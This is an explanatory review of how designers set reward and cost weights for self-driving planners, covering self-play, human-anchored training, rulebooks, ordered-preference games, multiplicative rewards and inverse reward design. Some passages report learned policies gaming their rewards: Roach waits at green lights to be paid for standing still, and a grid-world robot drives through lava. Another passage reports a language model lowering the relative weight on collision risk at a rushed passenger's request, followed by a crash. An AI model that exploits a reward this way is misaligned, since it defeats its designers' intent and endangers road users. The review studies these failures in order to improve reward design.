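The Intelligent Driver Model is a standard formula that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the gap ahead. Cars driven this way are predictable, but in the interactive scenes the policy hit them eight times as often as it hit copies of itself. The 21.2 per cent figure for recorded cars overstates the danger from real people, because a recorded car keeps going even when any human would brake.

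The policy did worse around cautious cars than around aggressive ones. The aggressive cars probably drive more like the copies of itself that it trained against. The simple reward has no term for comfort, so the copies accelerate and brake hard, and a policy trained in such traffic may drive as if the car ahead will be gone sooner than it is.

In tests at intervals during training, the policy's collision rate against the Intelligent Driver Model stayed about ten times as high as against copies of itself, with no steady improvement. The gap was even larger under a more complex reward that included comfort and lane keeping. That reward had a collision coefficient of 3.0, compared with 0.5 in the simple reward, so a heavier collision weight did not by itself prepare the policy for unfamiliar drivers.

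Other training partners produce the same kind of dependence. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only against replayed human drivers. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed drivers, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes with copies of themselves.

Self-play does not always beat simpler training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled only the ego vehicle during training with versions that also controlled up to ten nearby vehicles. Average performance on six closed-loop tests was about the same, even though the self-play versions received twice as many training updates.

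### A cautious setting that crashed more often

The three driving styles in BehaviorBench come from one reward-conditioned policy. The researchers had each style drive the ego vehicle among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The aggressive style collided most, as intended, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers attribute the cautious style's extra collisions to hesitation, which can provoke conflicts in dense traffic that a more decisive driver would avoid.

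The settings suggest another possible cause:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision coefficient | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Off-road coefficient | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Comfort coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Highest speed at which reaching the goal counts | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Preferred offset from lane centre | 0 m | 0 m | 0.5 m |

The cautious and normal styles have the same collision coefficient, but the cautious style has a heavier penalty for harsh movements, a lower speed at the goal and stricter lane keeping. It also prefers to drive half a metre off-centre in the lane, which leaves less room on one side and could cause collisions on its own. Because all these settings changed together, the test can't separate the effect of the offset from that of the hesitation. It does show that a designer can't rely on a style's label, and that a stronger preference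 for comfort may conflict with safety when avoiding a crash requires hard braking.

### Choosing ranges instead of weights

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls Gigaflow's reward conditioning highly effective at preparing a policy for unfamiliar drivers, but lists two drawbacks: it requires an enormous amount of training, and it shifts the design effort from shaping the reward to searching for a good distribution of coefficients.

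Gigaflow illustrates the second drawback. It varies ten settings at random, so the designer chooses twenty end points and the shape of each distribution, then ten final values for the car that will actually drive. The ranges also determine what traffic the policy encounters. If Tartu's drivers drew collision coefficients between 0.1 and 1, the traffic would be safer, but the policy would get less practice at avoiding reckless drivers.

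However, Gigaflow's results suggest that the ranges need not be exact. A wrong weight spoils a policy trained on that weight alone, but a range that is a little too wide mostly adds some strange drivers, who help make the policy robust. Conditioning also makes the last stage of tuning much less work, because a new style needs no retraining.

Sisask and colleagues in Tartu used a similar conditioning scheme, but it was not enough to match Gigaflow's results. Their better policy collided in 2.20 per cent of Waymax scenarios, about five times Gigaflow's rate, and scored 29 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. Their training was also much shorter, their model smaller and their maps different, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

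Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the final driving style by adjusting the coefficients until the policy drives like an ideal recorded driver. That would probably work for the lane-position and comfort coefficients, which visibly change trajectories. It would work less well for the collision coefficient, for the same reason that the Washington recordings could not determine the conflict weight.

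### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another approach keeps self-play but penalises the policy for driving unlike people. Researchers first train a model, called the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers. The anchor gives a probability for each action a human might take in a situation. The policy then trains by self-play, with an extra penalty on the difference between its action probabilities and the anchor's.

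Cornelisse and colleagues use

training loss = loss from the reward + λ · D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the anchor brakes for a merging car 90 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps going. D is 0 if the policy does the same, about 0.37 if it brakes half the time and about 1.76 if it brakes 10 per cent of the time. The number λ sets how much this difference counts.

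Their reward is as simple as possible: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They contrast it with Gigaflow's nine individually tuned terms. They trained policies on about 63 years of simulated driving, with anchors based on different amounts of human data, and tested them on 10,000 unseen scenes among replayed human drivers:

| Policy | Human driving used | Caused a collision | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
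|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving reduced its at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. But the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate barely changed.

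The anchor mainly changed how the cars drove. Cars trained by self-play alone rushed, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored cars took 6.4 seconds, kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions. The anchor raised the human-likeness score from 0.680 to 0.725, but more data did not raise it further, and the imitation model still scored higher, at 0.755.

With a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, driving has the same expected reward as staying parked when half of all trips end in a crash. The anchored policy crashes far less often under a reward that is no stricter, partly because the human drivers it resembles leave more room.

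*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger anchor, pretrained on Waymo's recordings. The policy earns extra reward for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability, and loses reward when its overall action probabilities differ from the anchor's. Human-likeness rose from 0.710 with plain self-play to 0.741. For each car, the closest of several simulated trajectories was on average 4.1 metres from the recorded one, compared with 12.7 metres without the anchor.

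Chang and colleagues found that with the anchor they could remove the goal-reaching reward without losing performance, which leaves one fewer weight to set. But they still set the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by hand, at 0.75 each, and the anchor adds two weights, one for each way of applying it. Cornelisse and colleagues also have to choose their anchor's weight, λ. If it is too low, the policy still drives unlike a human, and if it is too high, the policy copies the anchor's mistakes.

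An anchor can also limit what a policy learns. *TerraZero* argues that this kind of training ties behaviour to the recorded demonstrations, whereas self-play could explore beyond them. Recordings from one city may also be a poor guide to driving in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a policy without collecting any driving data there.

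The evidence for anchoring comes from simulation, and collision rates depend heavily on the test. Policies trained by self-play without an anchor collided in 2.1 per cent of Cornelisse and colleagues' scenes but in 9.5 per cent of BehaviorBench's random scenes, although both studies replayed Waymo recordings in versions of the same simulator. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their anchored policies on the 200 most difficult interactive scenes they could find, where the policies collided in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent. Some of these collisions were hardly avoidable, because a replayed car cut in abruptly and could not react.

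## What can replace or discipline hand tuning?

Designers who use recorded driving or self-play still have to choose some numbers. Some researchers try to do without weights by ranking the objectives. Others keep the weights and look for better ways to set or check them.

### Ranking the objectives

A hard constraint is the simplest kind of ranking, but it gives no guidance when every available plan breaks it. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to rank many objectives without ever treating a plan as infeasible, because a car with only bad options still has to pick the least bad one. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company.

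In this system, a rule measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, and zero means full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could count the seconds spent above the limit. A yes-or-no rule would work less well, because a car that had to speed for a moment would gain nothing by slowing down again. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes even if it can't stop in time.

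A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it does worse on, it does better on some higher-priority rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way.

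A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Suppose a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the ego vehicle can either squeeze past inside the lane or cross the line to leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, both plans are acceptable, and a manufacturer or local regulator can rank the two rules later. In the researchers' test, the planner crossed the line when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did.

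A ranking can also contain an ethical decision. In another test, the planner suddenly registered two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. At 9.5 m/s, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When a single rule based on impact speed covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit the vehicle there. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault above avoiding those caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. By choosing this ranking, the researchers put avoiding blame above any reduction in impact speed, even though they set no weight.

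Censi and colleagues argue that a country should settle priorities like this one through public debate and regulation rather than leave them to engineers. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", arranged in about a dozen priority groups. Rules of equal rank still need weights. In a third test, the planner added a penalty for changing lane near a junction to a constant times a penalty for turning, and changing the constant changed the path. The three tests show that priorities can steer a planner as intended, but they include no comparison with a planner that uses a weighted sum, so they can't show that priorities lead to better driving.

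### A centimetre for ten minutes

Strict priority has a serious drawback. Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a cyclist and can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Gap to the cyclist | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 1.50 m | 0 s |
| Wait for a wider road | 1.51 m | 600 s |

If a planner always ranks a larger gap above a shorter delay, it will wait ten minutes to widen the gap by one centimetre. A planner that minimises a weighted sum would make that choice only if its weight per metre of gap were more than 60,000 times its weight per second of delay.

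The problem is worse for collision risk. Two plans rarely have exactly the same estimated collision probability, so a planner that ranked this probability first would seldom reach the second rule. Staying parked would usually carry the lowest risk, so the car might never set off.

The usual answer is a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't count. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule has this form:

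violation = max(0, C0 − gap)

where C0 is the gap that counts as sufficient. With C0 at 1.5 metres, both plans have a violation of zero, so delay decides and the car overtakes. But if the road were slightly narrower and the gap only 1.49 metres, overtaking would violate the rule by a centimetre and the car would wait ten minutes after all. The threshold removes the problem above 1.5 metres and leaves it in place below. A designer could soften this by setting a low threshold in the top rule, for gaps that are never acceptable, and adding a weighted penalty for gaps that are merely uncomfortable. That brings back a weight, though only for the range in which a trade-off makes sense.

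A threshold in metres is at least easier to discuss than a weight, because a cyclist can have an opinion about 1.5 metres without knowing anything about the planner. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such numbers from local driving while giving the safety rules priority over them. Recordings should help with this because they show how much room drivers normally leave, but they would be a poor guide to the smallest acceptable gap, for the same reason that they hardly determined the conflict weight in Washington.

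### Ordered preferences in games

Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues extended this idea to several drivers in *Posetal Games* (2022). The name comes from "poset", short for partially ordered set. Each driver judges outcomes by measures ranked in order of importance, though some pairs of measures may be left unranked. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no driver has an alternative they strictly prefer.

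In the crossing game, suppose the other car has priority, and both drivers care first about avoiding a crash and then about respecting priority. These two rules alone allow two equilibria. In one, the ego vehicle yields and the other car goes. In the other, both cars yield, because the driver with priority has no reason to move. If the designer adds avoiding delay as the lowest-ranked rule, the driver with priority prefers to go, and only the intended outcome remains. The ranking needs no numerical weight, whereas a weighted penalty had to exceed 3 to stop the ego vehicle from taking the other driver's turn.

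In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. Adding a lower-ranked rule, or ranking two rules that were unranked, can remove equilibria but never create one, because a driver who had a reason to abandon a plan under the original rules still has that reason. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the ranking and let manufacturers add their own preferences below it without creating new, possibly illegal equilibria. Changing a weight, by contrast, can create equilibria. Raising the crash penalty in the crossing game from 1.5 to 10 replaces one equilibrium with two different ones.

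The guarantee doesn't ensure that any equilibrium will remain, and it applies only if the drivers share the assumed ranking. Also, if the other driver stops and waves the ego vehicle through, a planner that strictly ranks right of way above delay will wait indefinitely, unless the designer has written the rule so that a wave gives up the right of way.

The evidence comes from ships, whose pairwise duties under maritime law can conflict when a third vessel is present. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn to give way to a vessel crossing its path. In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, Lercher and colleagues showed that every rule violation was either physically unavoidable or forced by another rule that did not rank lower. Their planner also worked without the full knowledge of other vessels' private preferences that earlier games of this kind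 had assumed. The result may not carry over to driving, because a car at a junction has much less time to plan than a ship.

### Scores that a failure sets to zero

A score can also give safety priority by multiplication. The nuPlan benchmark takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, respect for speed limits and comfort, then multiplies it by zero if the car causes a serious failure such as a collision. This addresses one of Knox and colleagues' objections to sums, that a smooth ride can make up for a crash.

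Multiplying a plan's score by zero if it crashes still trades crash risk against other goals when the outcome is uncertain. A plan that has a 1 per cent chance of a crash and otherwise scores 95 averages about 94, so it beats a plan with no risk that scores 93. The penalty for a crash is whatever the drive would otherwise have scored, so the designer has set a weight for crashes without choosing it. All crashes also score zero, however severe, so a planner that can't avoid a collision gains nothing by braking. A rule based on impact energy would still reward it for slowing down.

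Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use multiplication in the reward for a learned policy. At each time step, the reward is

r = (percentage of the route just completed) × (product of the soft penalties) − T

A soft penalty is a factor of 1 when the car obeys a rule and less than 1 when it doesn't. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, the car would earn half as much for every metre it drove above the speed limit. A collision or other major failure ends the run, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for collisions and running red lights.

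Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, an earlier policy whose reward adds up terms for the desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate what is desired at each moment. Because the reward paid the car for standing still at a red light, the policy sometimes learned to wait at green lights for the next red. The team trained a policy on each reward with two batch sizes, where the batch size is the number of time steps that the algorithm averages over before each adjustment. The figures are driving scores out of 100 in CARLA:

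| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 | 38 |

CaRL's and Roach's rewards gave similar results when each was used with its better batch size. The 4-point gap is small compared with the spread between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3 points for CaRL and 7 for Roach. The main advantage of CaRL's reward is that it works with large batches, which make it practical to train on far more driving. Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million time steps, along with the batch size, raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. The published version of Roach scored 22, but most of CaRL's lead over it probably comes from the extra training.

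Summing reward terms may not have been what held Roach back. Gigaflow's reward sums nine terms, and its policy trained successfully on far more driving than CaRL's. The obstacle may instead have been Roach's hand-written rules for ideal speed and position, which CaRL's reward also removes.

The best rule-based planners outscored CaRL. One scored 73 on the same CARLA routes, though it had privileged information about upcoming hazards. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, a rule-based planner scored 92.1, while CaRL scored 90.6, the highest of the learned planners compared.

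The reward also fails Knox and colleagues' simpler test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 1, netting 49, while a parked car earns nothing. Parking is therefore never the better choice, however high the crash rate. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that a policy early in training still gains by driving. A trained policy does lose points by crashing, because it forfeits the rest of the route, but the loss shrinks from 51 points at the halfway mark to 6 when 5 per cent of the route is left.

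However, the reward has no term for delay. Waiting counts against the car only because the learning algorithm discounts later rewards, so the discount factor acts as a delay weight. The designer also has to choose which failures end a run, the size of each soft penalty, and the limits for comfort. The comfort limits were wide in CARLA, and the researchers warn that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. On nuPlan, where a simulation continues after the car has finished its route, they had to add a small bonus for every time step without a failure, which the designer must weigh against progress, as with the terms of any other sum.

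### Treating the weights as evidence

A designer can also keep the weighted sum but stop the planner from taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat hand-set weights as evidence of what the designer wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats recorded driving. They call the method inverse reward design. It assumes that designers tend to pick weights that lead to good behaviour in the situations they tested:

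P(chosen weights, given the true weights) ∝ exp(β × true score of the resulting behaviour in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then inverts this formula to give a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose a designer tests the planner on the road where overtaking the cyclist scores 2 for closeness and waiting takes 8 seconds, and settles on a closeness weight of 5 and a delay weight of 1. Any ratio of closeness weight to delay weight above 4 would have made the car wait, so the test doesn't distinguish 5 from 20. On a road with the same closeness score but a 16-second wait, a planner that uses the ratio of 5 overtakes, because overtaking costs 10 and waiting costs 16. A planner that uses the worst case over all ratios from 4 to 20 waits, because overtaking could cost as much as 40.

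The method's main advantage is that the second planner is cautious only where the tests were uninformative. But its behaviour depends on the upper limit of 20. With a limit of 100, it would wait behind the cyclist for up to 200 seconds. The designer has to choose this range, the value of β and how heavily the planner should guard against the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world, where a robot had to reach a target and keep off the grass. The designer's test maps contained no lava, so the chosen reward had no meaningful weight for it. On new maps that had lava, a robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava, while a cautious robot using inverse reward design went around it. The experiment included no other agents, so it doesn't show how the method would perform in traffic, where too much caution can itself cause conflicts.

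*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces the uncertainty by having the designer compare reward functions. Software selects the comparisons that should be most informative. This approach clearly outperformed the original method in new test environments.

### One scenario at a time

Designers often have to keep retuning the weights because a change that fixes one scenario makes another worse. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer choose weights for each scenario separately, then combines them using the same kind of inference.

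In the cyclist example, suppose the designer wants the car to wait on a road where waiting takes 8 seconds, but to overtake on one where it takes 16. A ratio of 10 gives the right behaviour on the first road and a ratio of 3 gives it on the second, but each would be wrong on the other road. Together, the designer's two answers place the true ratio between 4 and 8, as a recorded driver's choices on these roads would, even though the designer never found a number that worked on both.

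The researchers recruited 30 people online to set weights for a grid world with sliders, and ran a further study with a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across both tasks, designing for one scenario at a time took 51 per cent less time on average than designing for all of them together, and led to 70 per cent less regret (the true reward lost by following the designed reward) in new scenarios. In follow-up experiments the reductions were smaller, at 26 per cent for time and 44 per cent for regret. The advantage was greatest when each scenario involved only some of the cost terms. Otherwise the two approaches did about equally well.

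Driving scenarios often meet that condition, since few scenes combine a cyclist, a red light and a motorway merge. However, the participants were copying a trajectory the researchers had shown them, whereas an engineer has to decide what good driving looks like as well as find weights that produce it.

### Searching for scenarios that expose bad weights

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* has software propose the scenarios that the designer would otherwise have to think of. After each round of tuning, the software works out which weights could still plausibly be the true ones and searches for the scenario in which the designer's next revision would most reduce that uncertainty. The designer then revises the weights so that the car behaves well in that scenario, and the process repeats.

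If the ratio of the closeness weight to the delay weight could still be anywhere from 4 to 20, asking the designer about a road with a 6-second wait would not narrow the range, because the car should wait at every ratio in it. Asking about a road with a 24-second wait would rule out about half the range, because the car should wait there only if the ratio is above 12.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car that had to move to the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, deciding whether to overtake or slow down. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms. A program with known true weights played the designer in one set of experiments, and robotics experts did in another. The proposed scenarios were harder to handle with the current weights, and the car's behaviour in new scenarios improved faster than with the alternatives. One failure this search uncovered was the crash on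 a nearly empty road described earlier.

This is the most relevant driving result for treating weights as evidence, but the task was simple. The other cars kept a constant speed, so no scenario could reveal a failure in negotiation. The method also assumes that a single set of weights gives good driving everywhere. Calò and colleagues found no such set for their path planner. With a planner like that, the search would keep finding failures that the designer could not fix by changing the weights without causing others. Those failures would at least show the designer that the cost function needs a new term.

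### Checking a reward against people's rankings

People may find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to set a weight. The metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, turns such judgements into a score for the reward function:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the person does. The result ranges from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement.

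The paper illustrates this with a reward function that gives 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so it ranks above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take that gamble but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 100 points, the gamble is worth −1 and the coefficient rises to 1.

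This check needs no trained policy, so a designer can repeat it in seconds. But any crash penalty above 90 points would also score 1 in this example. To tell a penalty of 100 from a penalty of a million, the designer would have to ask about much smaller risks. Few people could say whether they would accept one crash in 100,000 trips or only one in a million. The coefficient can reveal gross errors in a collision weight, but it can't determine the weight's value.

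A high coefficient doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn well, either, as the earlier Gran Turismo study suggests.

In a first user study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues used. They chose a reward function that trained a good policy 41 per cent more often when they could see the coefficient, and 82 per cent of them preferred to have it.

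Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task that is closer to tuning a planner. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip an expert preferred, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient:

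| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Landings on the pad by the trained policy | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Those who saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less mental effort. The difference in landings is large but uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Both groups had the information needed to work out the agreement themselves, so summing it up in one number seems to have helped. The coefficient did not save much labour, since people still adjusted the weights more than 40 times.

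For that reason, Muslimani and colleagues also let an algorithm adjust the reward to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this method captured different driving styles more clearly than the standard way of learning from preferences. Someone still has to choose which drives to compare and whose ranking to follow.

### Weights set by request

Many passengers could say that they feel sick or are running late, but few could adjust a weight on jerk. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to turn passengers' requests into planner settings. The model receives the passenger's request, the traffic situation and a description of each cost term. It then proposes a target speed and a whole number from 1 to 10 for each of six weights, and describes the change in everyday language. The planner uses the new settings only after the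 passenger approves the description.

The team tried eight requests in a simulated merge. For "Be conservative", the car averaged 3.14 m/s and completed the merge in 10.4 seconds. For "We are very late, please be quick", it averaged 3.52 m/s and took 10.0 seconds. The surrounding traffic limited how much the results could differ.

The model changed the weights in sensible directions, but the driving did not always change to match. After "I'm feeling dizzy", the model raised the weights on acceleration and steering rate from their usual 5 to 7. Yet the car accelerated slightly harder on average than after a request to drive normally (0.25 m/s² compared with 0.22), and it turned the wheel slightly faster. These differences are small and could be noise, since the planner samples at random, but there is no sign that the dizzy passenger got the smoother ride described in the text they would have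 approved.

The requests also affect people outside the car. For the very late passenger, the model set the speed weight to 9 and the collision weight to 5, while for the dizzy passenger it set both to 5. Relative to speed, collision risk therefore counted little more than half as much for the late passenger as for the dizzy one. A large fixed penalty on collision probabilities above 5 per cent, which the model can't change, limits this effect.

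That penalty did not prevent a crash in a second scenario, where the car had to merge next to a driver who would not give way. When the researchers described the car as already merged and facing no immediate risk, the model produced weights for fast acceleration, and the car collided before it had finished merging. With a description that put safety first, the car yielded but was slow to pick up speed afterwards. Starting with the cautious description and switching to the first one after the merge gave good results in both phases. Safety therefore depends on an accurate description at every moment. An engineer also still sets the base scale of each weight, which the researchers had tuned by hand.

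Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine what passengers say with what they do. A passenger who steers away from a traffic cone may also move the car off the lane centre and towards a puddle. Software that learns only from the steering could conclude that the passenger likes puddles. If the passenger also says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model can identify which cost term they mean, suggest a change to its weight and state how confident it is. The update for each weight is

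change = (σ² × D + M) / (Λσ² + 1)

D is how much the steering correction changed that term, M is the change suggested by the language model, and σ² is the uncertainty in that suggestion. A larger Λ keeps the weight closer to its old value, and Λ is large for terms that the passenger didn't mention. With Λ at 1 and low uncertainty (σ² = 0.1), the update is 91 per cent of M plus 9 per cent of D. With high uncertainty (σ² = 10), the shares are reversed. With Λ at 100, neither M nor D has much effect.

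In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, combining steering corrections with a language model's suggestion gave an error of 0.08 in the learned weights, compared with 0.59 from steering alone. The suggestion alone did almost as well, though the language model had received a description of the steering correction. Real people were less precise, and in a study of 15 non-experts using a gaming steering wheel, the combined method had a significantly lower error than either source alone. When one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, the combined method prevented the weights from shifting the wrong way.

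Participants preferred the combined method to learning from steering alone and found it easier to understand, but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use or more predictable. The researchers had shown them the behaviour to teach the car, so the study doesn't test whether people can convey their own preferences.

Processing a comment took roughly 3 to 6 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s covers 30 to 60 metres. A passenger's comment can therefore change how the car passes the next set of cones, but the passenger has to use the steering wheel for the current set. The software can also adjust only the terms that its designer included, at most six in the driving tests. If none of them measures the distance to cyclists, the software has no weight to change when a passenger asks for more room around a cyclist.
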